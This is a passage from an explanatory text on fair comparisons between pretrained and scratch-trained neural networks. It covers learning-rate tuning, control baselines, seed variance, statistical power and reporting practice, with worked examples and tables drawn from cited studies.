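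The two encoders also learned from different sources, the transformer from unlabelled images and the ResNet from ImageNet labels, so the experiment can't show whether the architecture or the source made the difference. Chen and colleagues used one seed and one training recipe for all four combinations. The recipe was the default for the pretrained transformer, and a randomly initialised transformer might have done better with a recipe tuned for it.

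Both arms should also learn from the same target examples. Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026), in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, found that the choice of demonstrations often affected a robot's success more than the training seed did. In simulation they therefore trained every policy on five random subsets of demonstrations. They also nested the subsets, so each set of 50 demonstrations contained the corresponding set of 30. Without nesting, a difference in success between 30 and 50 demonstrations could come from one set having better demonstrations.

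Finally, the pretrained and scratch networks should share a stopping rule, though not necessarily a stopping point. A pretrained network may peak after a few passes through the data and a scratch network much later, so a rule such as "stop when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves" is fairer than a fixed step chosen to suit one of them. A shared rule can still favor a network with noisy results. In their simulated imitation tasks, Hansen and colleagues followed earlier practice and averaged each policy's three best test results over 100 passes. Under this method, a policy whose success rate fluctuates tends to score higher than a steady one with the same average. Kim and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best saved version of each policy on 100 simulated environments and then scoring it on 300 different ones.

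Kim and colleagues used a strong scratch baseline, with depth images and recent actions as extra inputs, and their pretrained versions were the same policy with pretrained features added. In simulation, neither of the two general-purpose pretrained networks, DINOv2 and Theia, beat the baseline at sliding a book into a tight shelf, and Theia also did no better at putting a peg in a hole. On a real robot, however, Theia significantly improved performance on the book task, with both 192 and 288 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues suspect that features learned from real photographs suit simulated images badly, an explanation Hansen and colleagues had offered four years earlier. The real-robot result is less certain than the simulation results because it rests on one trained policy per method and 30 attempts with each.

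### The learning rate

Using the same learning rate for fine-tuning and training from scratch will often be wrong for at least one of them. Random weights usually have to change a lot before a network does anything useful, so they need large steps. Pretrained weights usually need small steps, which is why Birchfield gave the backbone a lower rate than the head.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an experimenter tries two learning rates on each arm and records accuracy after the same number of steps.

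| | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 45% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | 78% | 64% |

At the lower learning rate, fine-tuning is ahead by 33 points, but at the higher rate it is behind by 6. When each method uses its better learning rate, fine-tuning is ahead by 8. All three comparisons accurately describe the same four runs, but a paper that reported only one could conclude that transfer is excellent, harmful or modestly useful.

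Eng (2026), in *Architecture Shapes Transfer Specificity in Implicit Neural Representations*, studied small networks that each store a single function. Given a position and a time, such a network returns the function's value there, for instance the temperature at one point of a cooling rod. Eng trained networks for 1,500 steps on the solution of an equation at one setting, such as one rate of heat diffusion. Eng then fine-tuned them for 300 steps on the solution at a different setting, and trained new networks on that solution from scratch, also for 300 steps. The score was the scratch network's error divided by the fine-tuned network's error, so a score of 10 means that transfer cut the error tenfold.

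In the main experiments, the scratch networks trained at a learning rate of 0.001 and the fine-tuned ones at 0.0001. On the heat equation, a network with sine-wave activations (a SIREN) scored 10.8. When Eng retrained the scratch networks at 0.0001 to match fine-tuning, the score rose to 250.9. On two other equations, with other types of network, the scores rose from 4.8 to 353.3 and from 19.5 to 1,974. The fine-tuned networks were the same in both comparisons. The scores rose because 300 steps at the lower rate are too few to make much progress from random weights.

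Identical settings gave fine-tuning a larger advantage, but Eng kept the smaller one as the main result because it answers the practical question of which starting point gives the lower error after a fixed amount of target training. It seems right to treat the matched runs as a secondary check on how much the initial weights matter when the optimiser is held fixed. But Eng chose the scratch learning rate of 0.001 without a search, so a better-tuned scratch network might shrink the advantage further. On these equations Eng also fine-tuned only at 0.0001, which leaves out one of the four cells in the table above.

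A report should include both the separately tuned comparison and the shared-rate comparison, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The separately tuned comparison depends on how hard the experimenter searched, and trying twenty settings for the favored method but only two for the baseline can produce a gap by itself. The shared-rate comparison involves no search, but its result holds only at that rate. If the two agree, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on tuning. On the heat equation they disagree by a factor of more than 20, and readers need to know about a disagreement like that before they quote either number.

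### Tuning with almost no data

Separate tuning requires spare labelled examples, but transfer learning is most attractive when there are none. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, which introduces the FEWTRANS benchmark. They point out that earlier studies often trained on a handful of images but chose the learning rate using a large validation set from the same dataset, which someone with only a handful of images could not do.

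It is also unsafe to borrow the settings from elsewhere. Luo and colleagues drew ten small tasks, with one labelled image per class, from a single collection of satellite photographs and searched for the best settings for each task. The best learning rate for the backbone ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005, a factor of 25, and the best training length from 15 to 40 passes through the data. On one such task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings. The settings that worked best on average also differed between datasets.

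Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to test on, doesn't solve the problem. With one image per class, there is nothing to hold out. With five images per class, five-fold cross-validation chooses settings by training on four, and those settings may not suit training on all five.

The *hyperparameter ensemble* avoids choosing a single setting by training the model at every setting on a small grid and averaging the models' output scores. The centre of the grid comes from a separate dataset, and the learning rates range from one-fifth of the central value to five times it. On the satellite photographs, nine combinations of learning rates gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, averaging 60.0%, and the ensemble scored 70.2%. On photographs of aircraft it scored 63.4%, slightly better than the best single combination. The method requires many training runs, and its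 score describes the combined models rather than the single model a user might want to deploy. It also lowers the score of methods that work only at a few settings, although the correlation between a method's sensitivity to its settings and the size of this penalty was modest (0.38).

Every method in FEWTRANS starts from a pretrained model, so the benchmark has no training-from-scratch baseline. An experimenter could add one under the same protocol, but it would need its own hyperparameter grid. On a grid centred on learning rates that work well for fine-tuning, a network trained from scratch would barely learn, like Eng's matched baseline.

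With tuning handled this way, plain fine-tuning was competitive with more elaborate methods. Luo and colleagues tested each method on 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets, starting from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. When they used only CLIP's image encoder, training a new output layer on frozen features scored 77.2% on average and full fine-tuning scored 81.0%. Seven methods that train only a small number of weights scored between 81.2% and 82.3%. When they included the text encoder, fine-tuning everything scored 82.7%, ahead of all six methods designed for models with both encoders, the best of which reached 81.5%. On classes absent from the training images, all six scored below unadapted CLIP (69.3%), whereas full fine-tuning reached 71.3%.

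Luo and colleagues conclude that sophisticated methods often have negligible advantages over fine-tuning. For image-only models, this is a slight overstatement. The confidence intervals overlap, but all methods were tested on the same tasks, so much of the width of those intervals reflects variation between tasks that affects every method alike. In a separate paired test over 6,000 tasks, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to matter for most purposes.

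### A floor and a ceiling

Even a well-tuned scratch baseline leaves open how good either arm is. Both might be useless, or both nearly perfect. Atanov, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning*, propose three controls that together give the result a scale:

- The blind guess is the best single answer that ignores the input, such as the most common class or, for a measured quantity, the median.
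- The scratch model has the same architecture as the pretrained one, starts from random weights and trains on the same target examples.
- Maximal supervision also starts from random weights but trains on a very large target set, to estimate the best performance within reach.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it to a blind guess. A score of 90% is excellent with 1,000 equally common classes, but if nine-tenths of the images belong to one class, always guessing that class scores just as well. Atanov and colleagues point to an earlier published comparison of pretrained models in which the errors on estimating depth from photographs were no better than a blind guess, so the differences between those models meant little.

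The three controls combine in the *calibrated risk*. If $R_f$ is the test error of the transferred model, and $R_{\text{blind}}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the errors of the blind guess and of maximal supervision, then

$$cR_f = \frac{R_f - R_{\max}}{R_{\text{blind}} - R_{\max}}$$

A value of 1 means the model does no better than a blind guess, and 0 means it does as well as a model trained on the very large target set. The same formula gives the calibrated risk of the model trained from scratch, $cR_{\text{scratch}}$. In an invented example, a depth-estimation task has an error of 20 cm for a blind guess and 4 cm after training on the very large target set.

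| Target images | Scratch error | Fine-tuned error | $cR_{\text{scratch}}$ | $cR_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 cm | 13.6 cm | .90 | .60 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 cm | 8.0 cm | .50 | .25 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 cm | 5.2 cm | .10 | .075 |

With 1,000 images, fine-tuning removes half of the calibrated risk that remains after training from scratch. With 10,000 images it removes a quarter, but this reduces the error by only 4 mm. This is a reason to report the errors alongside the calibrated figures.

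To get one number for all sizes of target set, Atanov and colleagues plot $cR_f$ against $cR_{\text{scratch}}$ and measure how far the curve lies below the diagonal, where the two would be equal. Dividing by the whole area under the diagonal gives the *calibrated cumulative improvement*:

$$CCI = \frac{\int (cR_{\text{scratch}} - cR_f)\, d(cR_{\text{scratch}})}{\int cR_{\text{scratch}}\, d(cR_{\text{scratch}})}$$

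In the example, joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of .165 between the curve and the diagonal, out of .40 below the diagonal, so the CCI is .41. Integrating over the scratch model's progress gives equal weight to equal amounts of learning. Averaging over the number of images would be simpler, but it would give more than nine-tenths of the weight to the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 images, where little changes.

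Atanov and colleagues applied this to one architecture, ResNet-50, pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images by eight different methods. The target tasks were three kinds of image classification and two tasks that require predicting depth or surface orientation at every pixel. The supplement to *Simple Control Baselines* lists all the scores. SwAV, one of the stronger methods, scored 1.03 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), .62 on satellite photographs, .61 on ImageNet, .38 on depth and .30 on surface orientation. A score above 1 means the pretrained model beat maximal supervision over much of the range. This can happen on CIFAR-100 because maximal supervision there uses only 50,000 images, too few for the network to reach its best performance.

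They conclude from scores like these that this kind of pretraining helps classification more than it helps pixel-wise tasks, and that research on pretraining may have been tuned towards classification. The pattern is clear on CIFAR-100 and the satellite photographs. It is less consistent on ImageNet, where three of the eight methods scored lower than on both pixel-wise tasks, even though the encoders had already trained on ImageNet's images. The pretraining images also matter. SwAV's score for surface orientation rose from .30 to .47 when it was pretrained on indoor scenes like those in the pixel-wise tasks.

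The learning rate may account for some of the remaining gap. On CIFAR-100 and the satellite photographs, fine-tuning used a rate ten times lower than training from scratch. On the pixel-wise tasks, both methods used the higher rate, with only a gradual warm-up to protect the pretrained weights. Atanov and colleagues also caution that calibrated risks from different tasks are comparable only if each task's error is linearly related to the real quality of its predictions.

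Their finding about the size of the target set is better supported because it compares each task with itself. The best methods beat training from scratch at every size they tested, and the advantage shrank as the number of target images grew. With 100,000 images, the pixel-wise predictions of the pretrained and scratch models looked nearly alike.

### The question each baseline answers

There is no single correct baseline, because people compare a transferred model with something else for different reasons.

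| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same network from random weights, same settings | How much do the source weights matter at these settings? |
| Same network from random weights, tuned separately | Did the source task help this learner? |
| Best method that uses only target data | Is the pretrained model worth using? |
| Same network with weights from another source, or with its weights shuffled | Did the benefit depend on what this source taught? |
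| Same pretrained model without its latest stage of pretraining | What did that stage add? |
| Blind guess | Has the model learned anything from its inputs? |
| Maximal supervision | How much room for improvement is left? |

Chen and colleagues' robot results give two of these answers. The pretrained transformer's success rate was 18.9 points higher than that of the same transformer trained from random weights, and 14.9 points higher than that of the best scratch network, a ResNet. The first figure measures what pretraining did for the transformer, while the second is more useful to someone choosing a policy. When the pretrained encoder was kept frozen, success fell to 77.2%, below both scratch networks.

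Eng's experiments show why a fair comparison needs a control for the source task. The SIREN networks gained 23-fold from pretraining on a related curve, but they also gained 14-fold when the source and target were unrelated random curves, so much of the benefit evidently depended little on how the tasks were related. For ordinary ReLU networks the figures were 10.7 and 0.41, so an unrelated source left them worse off than training from scratch. In a fluid-flow test, fine-tuning a SIREN from its intact pretrained weights cut the scratch network's error by a factor of nearly four, but shuffling those weights before fine-tuning led to about three times the scratch network's error.

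"Pretraining" can also refer to different stages. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), robot policies trained from scratch succeeded 66.6% of the time on one benchmark, against 92.4% for policies that started from a model pretrained on images and text. *StarVLA-α* (2026) uses such a pretrained model as its baseline and tests whether further pretraining on robot data helps. It helped when the robot data closely matched the target task and could hurt when they didn't. This second result doesn't show that pretraining is optional for robots, because the baseline was already pretrained on images and text.

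## Random seeds and the danger of a single run

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with quite different scores. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the seed, and split the ten runs into two groups of five. Although both groups used the same algorithm, their average learning curves looked as if they came from different ones. A significance test gave *p* = .0016, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if both groups came from the same algorithm.

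A single split of ten runs shows that a false difference can appear, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated the rate in *How Many Random Seeds?* They took 42 runs of one algorithm on the same cheetah task, repeatedly drew two random groups, and counted how often a test declared the groups different. Such tests should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With five runs per group, one common test did so about 10% of the time and another slightly more than 5%. If one group had come from a pretrained network, a false difference would have looked like transfer.

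### What a seed changes

A seed normally fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples, any random augmentation and, in reinforcement learning, the random actions an agent tries. In some experiments it also decides which examples go into the training and test sets. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that even a fixed seed may not repeat a run exactly, because some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run.

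Slight differences matter because early training magnifies them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed a single weight in one of two identical copies of a small image network, then trained both on the same data in the same order. The training error rose a lot along the straight line between the two copies' final weights, which means that the copies had settled on separate solutions. Changes of the same size had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

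This sensitivity helps explain why the effects of different sources of randomness don't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread of final loss (the error that training reduces) for small language models, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was .0076 when only the initial weights varied, .0072 when only the data order varied, and .0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added together, the last figure would be about .0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread, so fixing the data order would not make the results much steadier.

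A network trained from scratch goes through the sensitive early phase during target training, whereas a pretrained network has usually passed it already. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable under fine-tuning. This fits Birchfield's cat-and-truck results, where the standard deviation across seeds was 6.8 points for training from scratch and 1.2 for fine-tuning. But stability depended on the tasks, and networks that moved from a 100-class image task to a 10-class one were more stable than networks that moved the other way. Longer pretraining made the image networks more stable, but on two of five language tasks a BERT model was least stable after its full two million pretraining steps. Kwok and colleagues measured whether two runs reach the same solution. Different solutions can score equally well, so an experimenter still has to measure the spread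 of scores in each arm.

Repeating only the fine-tuning does not vary the seed used in pretraining. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), seven models pretrained with different seeds were each fine-tuned with 14 seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. In a replication with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, it accounted for 73.6%, which is probably the better estimate. At that share, averaging ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model removes only about a quarter of the variance of a single run, while fine-tuning ten pretrained models once each and averaging the results removes 90%.

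Most people download one pretrained model and can't repeat its pretraining. They can run their own training with several seeds to find out whether that particular model helps, but to claim that the source task helps, they would need several models pretrained on it.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose that transfer truly raises the average score by .05, and that scores in each arm vary between runs with a standard deviation of .10. With *n* runs per arm, the observed gain varies around .05 with a standard deviation of

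$$.10 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

With one run per arm, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is .14, nearly three times the gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the network trained from scratch will score better 36% of the time.

| Runs per arm | Chance that transfer looks harmful | Chance of detecting the gain | Smallest gain that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
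| 1 | 36% | 6% | .277 |
| 5 | 21% | 12% | .124 |
| 20 | 6% | 35% | .062 |
| 63 | 0.3% | 80% | .035 |

The last two columns assume a two-sided test at the 5% level and a known spread. (In practice, a single run per arm gives no estimate of the spread, so no test is possible.) The chance of detecting a real effect is the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of runs per arm that achieves this is

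$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + .84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times .10^2}{.05^2} \approx 63$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\delta$ is the true gain, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and .84 from the 80% power. Because the gain enters as a square, detecting one half as large takes four times as many runs.

The last column shows that with five runs per arm, a gain has to reach .124 to pass the significance test, about two and a half times the true value. If researchers publish only significant gains, the published gains will be exaggerated.

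Sign reversals happen in practice too. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports running a self-improvement method for language models, based on majority voting, with three seeds on the same 175 problems. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. It gained 19 and lost 29 with the second seed, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third.

The arm whose scores vary more needs more runs. If the scratch scores have a standard deviation of .10 and the fine-tuned scores .03, an equal split needs 35 runs per arm, or 70 in total. Giving 41 runs to scratch and 13 to fine-tuning achieves the same power with 54. Scratch scores often vary more, so cutting scratch runs is a poor way to save compute.

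Researchers usually estimate the spread from a pilot study, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an accurate estimate of the spread gives a required sample of 17 runs per arm. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the spread by 40%, which reduces the calculated requirement to 7. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final sample larger than the formula gives.

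The number of runs needed also depends on how the experimenter summarises the learning curve. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two small agents, one with a memory and one without, to find and pick up a ball in a grid world. Each agent ran with the same 30 seeds. Reveron-Fonseca used the variation between runs to calculate how many seeds would be needed to detect a true difference between the agents with 80% power.

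| Measure | Seeds for a 5-point difference | Seeds for a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the learning curve | 9 | 3 |
| Final success rate | 43 | 11 |
| Whether the agent "acquired" the task (yes or no) | 369 | 93 |

The yes-or-no verdict requires two consecutive tests above a threshold, so it is closely related to time to threshold. It is also the noisiest measure. When Reveron-Fonseca retested the saved networks, changing only the random draws during testing, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs of the agent with memory. Testing each network three times would cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. Extra testing would help much less for final success, because most of the variation came from training.

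The agents differed much less in area (5.8 points) than in final success (25.1 points). Detecting those differences would take about seven seeds with the area and two with final success, even though the area looks like the best choice in the table. These figures come from one task and very small networks, so another experiment would need its own estimates.

### When pairing runs saves work

Pairing means giving both arms the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If a seed that does badly in one arm tends to do badly in the other, subtracting removes some of that shared variation. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that the saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two arms' scores. With equal spread in both arms, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho$. In the example above, the 63 runs per arm become 32 at a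 correlation of .5 and 7 at .9, although samples that small need a few extra runs. Pairing saves nothing if the correlation is zero and makes the estimate less precise if it is negative.

Sharma tested this in an economic simulator, running it with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds. The correlations ranged from .68 to .99. Under one of the government's training objectives, the paired analysis estimated the effect on wealth inequality at between −.052 and −.027. An unpaired analysis of the same runs gave −.097 to +.018, which leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain.

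Pairing runs by seed probably helps transfer experiments less, because the two arms start from different weights. They can still share the data. If each seed draws a new training and test split, a hard test set will lower both scores, so pairing should help. On a fixed split it may do nothing. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that matching seed numbers doesn't make runs identical when the training images differ. Pairing seems not to have helped with Reveron-Fonseca's agents, which differed in architecture. Their final scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the gap between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the paired gaps varied by about that much. Still, pairing takes no extra computing, and the data will show whether it helped.

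Pairing doesn't make up for a very small sample. The sign-flip test, a common paired test, randomly reverses the signs of the paired differences and measures how often the resulting average is at least as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight combinations of signs. Even if all three differences favor transfer, two of the eight combinations (all positive and all negative) are at least as extreme, so *p* can't fall below 2/8, or .25.

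Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends calling a gain significant only if it passes this test at the 5% level and has a confidence interval entirely above zero. With three seeds, none of the six modifications Du tried ever met this rule, though their average gains were 0.6 to 1.8 points. Du presents this as healthy caution, but with three seeds even a gain of 50 points would have failed. Du expects the rule to start detecting moderate gains at five seeds, but the smallest possible *p* is then still .0625, so it needs at least six.

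### Thirty comparisons of brain-signal models

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, show the value and limits of using five seeds to compare models across a research area. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have pretrained large networks on EEG recordings and reported gains on later tasks, but each used its own data splits and settings. Jeon and colleagues tested five of these models, and one of their own, with the same protocol on five datasets.

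The table gives the mean gain from pretraining for each of the 30 model-dataset pairs, with its standard deviation across five seeds. The gain is the score of the fine-tuned pretrained model minus the score of a model with the same architecture trained from random weights. Scores are accuracies for the four-class movement task and AUROC for the other tasks. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so .5 is guessing. Gains and losses larger than twice the standard deviation are in bold.

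| Model | Alzheimer's disease (APAVA) | Imagined movement, 4 classes (BCI IV 2a) | Imagined movement, 2 classes (Lee2019) | Slowed brain waves (TUSL) | Abnormal recordings (TUAB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | +.010 ± .141 | +.052 ± .030 | **+.237 ± .030** | +.147 ± .141 | **+.034 ± .012** |
| LaBraM | +.143 ± .166 | +.047 ± .041 | +.057 ± .054 | +.059 ± .075 | **+.061 ± .008** |
| EEGPT | +.018 ± .045 | +.003 ± .040 | −.005 ± .014 | +.154 ± .119 | −.004 ± .010 |
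| LUNA | **−.290 ± .035** | +.041 ± .085 | +.084 ± .058 | −.049 ± .157 | +.004 ± .009 |
| LuMamba | +.026 ± .030 | −.032 ± .044 | +.002 ± .008 | −.052 ± .110 | +.012 ± .012 |
| Their own model | **+.091 ± .042** | **+.061 ± .022** | +.013 ± .010 | +.072 ± .091 | −.017 ± .009 |

Of the 30 mean gains, 23 are positive, but only 5 exceed twice their seed spread. Jeon and colleagues call this cut-off a heuristic, and it is strict. With five seeds, twice the spread as they calculate it equals four standard errors, whereas a 95% confidence interval extends only about 2.8 standard errors from the mean. By the 95% standard, 7 gains and 2 losses are distinguishable from zero, and 5 results remain so after correction for testing 30 pairs.

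The other gains may still be real. If pretraining made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, 23 or more of the 30 results would be positive only about once in 400 tries. The pairs share models and datasets, so the true chance is higher than that. Pretraining probably helps a little on average (the mean gain is about +.03), but five seeds are too few to show which pairs benefit.

A single run can be misleading. For LaBraM on slowed brain waves, one seed gave a loss of .060, while the average over all five seeds was a gain of .059. Given the spread in the table, about a quarter of single-seed comparisons would show a loss, and reliably detecting a gain of this size would take roughly 16 paired seeds. CBraMod's gain on four-class imagined movement fell from .102 on one seed to .052 over five.

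The ± figures also measure different things in different columns. On TUSL and TUAB, each seed drew a new split with different people in the training and test sets, so the spread includes differences between groups of people. On the other three datasets, the split stayed fixed. The APAVA test set always contains the same four people, so running more seeds can't show how a model would do on anyone else.

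The one clear loss is LUNA's on APAVA. The pretrained model had trained at a learning rate ten times lower than its twin's, so Jeon and colleagues retrained both at three shared rates, with five seeds each, to check whether the mismatch had caused the loss. The pretrained model still did worse at all three, with differences of −.184, −.287 and −.124. The size of the loss varied more than twofold, however, and was smallest at the highest rate. With its weights frozen, the pretrained LUNA did no worse than its twin, so the harm seems to arise during fine-tuning.

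The untrained twins were most informative in the head-only tests, in which both the pretrained weights and the twin's random weights stayed frozen. On four further kinds of task, the twin matched or beat the pretrained model for 3 of 6 models on sleep stages, 3 of 6 on emotions, 2 of 5 on imagined movement and 1 of 6 on a brain response called the P300. On sleep stages, the pretrained LuMamba scored .565 and its untrained twin scored .601. Without the twin, pretraining would have looked successful, because a simple baseline that uses only the signal's power in five frequency bands scored about .52.

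But the untrained twin is also a random draw. On the original datasets, two draws of the same untrained network differed by .030 on average and by as much as .115. LuMamba scored .035 below its twin on sleep, so it makes more sense to conclude that pretraining had no measurable benefit than that it did harm.

Jeon and colleagues list several limits. They used one fine-tuning recipe, and tuning the learning rate for each model would have raised scores by about .03 on average, so the results are a lower bound for these models and not a ranking. TUSL and TUAB come from a hospital archive that also supplied pretraining data for most of the models, so some may have been pretrained on the test recordings. A filter error in their own model removes nearly everything above one cycle per second, and they developed that model partly on Lee2019. They also settled parts of the protocol after seeing early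 results, which makes the study exploratory. Of the five clear gains, two are on TUAB and two belong to the model with the faulty filters. The most convincing is the fifth, CBraMod's +.237 on Lee2019, which is nearly eight times its seed spread.

### Why averaging the best runs misleads

Some researchers run many seeds and report only the best ones. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) averaged the top 3 of 25 runs, each with a different seed and randomly chosen settings. Henderson and colleagues argued that picking the top runs can be misleading.

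The bias depends on how much scores vary within each arm. If scores follow a bell curve, the best 3 of 25 average about 1.6 standard deviations above the true mean. Suppose training from scratch averages .60 with a standard deviation of .10, and fine-tuning averages .65 with a standard deviation of .03. The top three scratch runs will average about .76 and the top three fine-tuned runs about .70, so a real gain of .05 from fine-tuning will look like a loss of .06. If the pretrained arm varies more, the bias favors it instead.

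If both arms have the same spread, that bias cancels only when they also get the same number of runs. The best 3 of 5 runs average just 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, while the best 3 of 25 average about 1.58. With a standard deviation of .10, an arm that gets 25 runs therefore gains about .10 over one that gets 5.

The 25 runs in Rusu and colleagues' experiments also differed in their settings, so picking the best ones was partly a way of tuning. An experimenter can tune without the selection bias by choosing settings from one batch of runs, repeating those settings with new seeds, and reporting every repeat.

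Selection can also happen within a single run. Agarwal and colleagues compared DER and CURL, two methods for learning Atari games from about two hours of play. CURL's published results used the highest scores from repeated tests, whereas DER's used scores from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published results. Jeon and colleagues found a similar effect in head-only tests on features from different layers of a network. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the result by .034 on average and by .191 in one case.

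It is unclear how common selective reporting is, partly because papers often don't mention seeds. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found such large differences between seeds in transformer text classifiers that it calls the results "effectively unknown". None of the earlier papers it draws on reported the effect of changing the seed, and it suggests that some researchers probably try seeds until they get a good result.

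### What to report instead

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed an anecdote. With several seeds, the usual summary is a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For *n* paired gains with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 2.78 for five seeds and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. LaBraM's gain on slowed brain waves has an interval of about −.045 to +.163, which conveys far more than "+.059, not significant". Agarwal and colleagues recommend intervals over significance tests for this reason. A yes-or-no verdict hides the size of the effect, and people often misread a non-significant result as proof that nothing happened.

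The formula assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which scores don't always have. The bootstrap avoids that assumption by drawing new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, thousands of times and measuring how much the average varies. Colas and colleagues warn against using it with fewer than 20 runs, since a handful of runs may not represent the full range of outcomes well. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it with only 3 to 10 runs per task, but they pool many tasks and resample within each one, so 5 runs on 26 games give 130 scores. Even then, they found that three runs per task gave intervals that were too narrow. For a single target task, the 20-run minimum from Colas and colleagues is safer.

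Pooling tasks also requires an average that one extreme score can't dominate. Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the earlier example of ten forward transfer scores, nine at +.25 and one at −4, the mean is −.18 and the interquartile mean is +.25. The interquartile mean describes the typical task better, but it leaves out the one failure, which matters in a study of negative transfer. An experimenter who uses it should also report how many tasks got worse and by how much.

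Testing many pairs creates false alarms even when each test is sound. In 30 tests at the 5% level with no real effects, one or two will look significant on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each *p*-value here must be .0017 or lower. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Jeon and colleagues used, is less strict. It ranks the 30 *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with .05 × *k*/30, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among accepted results to about 5%.

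Error bars also need labels. Under conference guidelines reproduced in *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. In its response to those guidelines, the paper reports that its main results came from single training runs. With five runs and a standard deviation of .10, the standard error is .045, so a reader who doesn't know which one a bar shows could misjudge how much the runs vary or how precise their average is.

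Many error bars reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as that uncertainty. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes defining the unit of analysis in its minimum steps for a sound evaluation. For a claim about a training method, that unit is normally the run, so five networks tested on 300 examples each give five independent results, not 1,500.

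A full report of the LaBraM result would include fine-tuning's average advantage over the untrained twin across five seeds, .059, and its 95% interval, −.045 to +.163. It would also note that each seed drew a new split of people and new random weights for the twin, and that all five fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained model.

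## Training length and the cost of the source task

Running more seeds makes a comparison more precise, but only at the training length the experimenter chose. A different length can change the result, as with the two drawer-opening robots. On the same task, pretraining can show a large gain after a short training run and no gain after a long one.

### Object detectors trained for longer

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested this on object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. At the time, most detectors started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. He and colleagues trained a standard detector on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 labelled photographs, from both pretrained and random weights. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for fine-tuning, except that they trained for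 longer and replaced a normalization method that works badly with the small batches detectors need.

The scores below are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects and places its boxes more accurately.

| Training steps | ResNet-50, scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, scratch | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
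| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

At 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, pretraining leads by about 3.5 points. At 540,000 steps, the networks trained from scratch are ahead by 0.2 and 0.5 points, leads too small to call them better. The pretrained networks gained less than a point from the extra steps.

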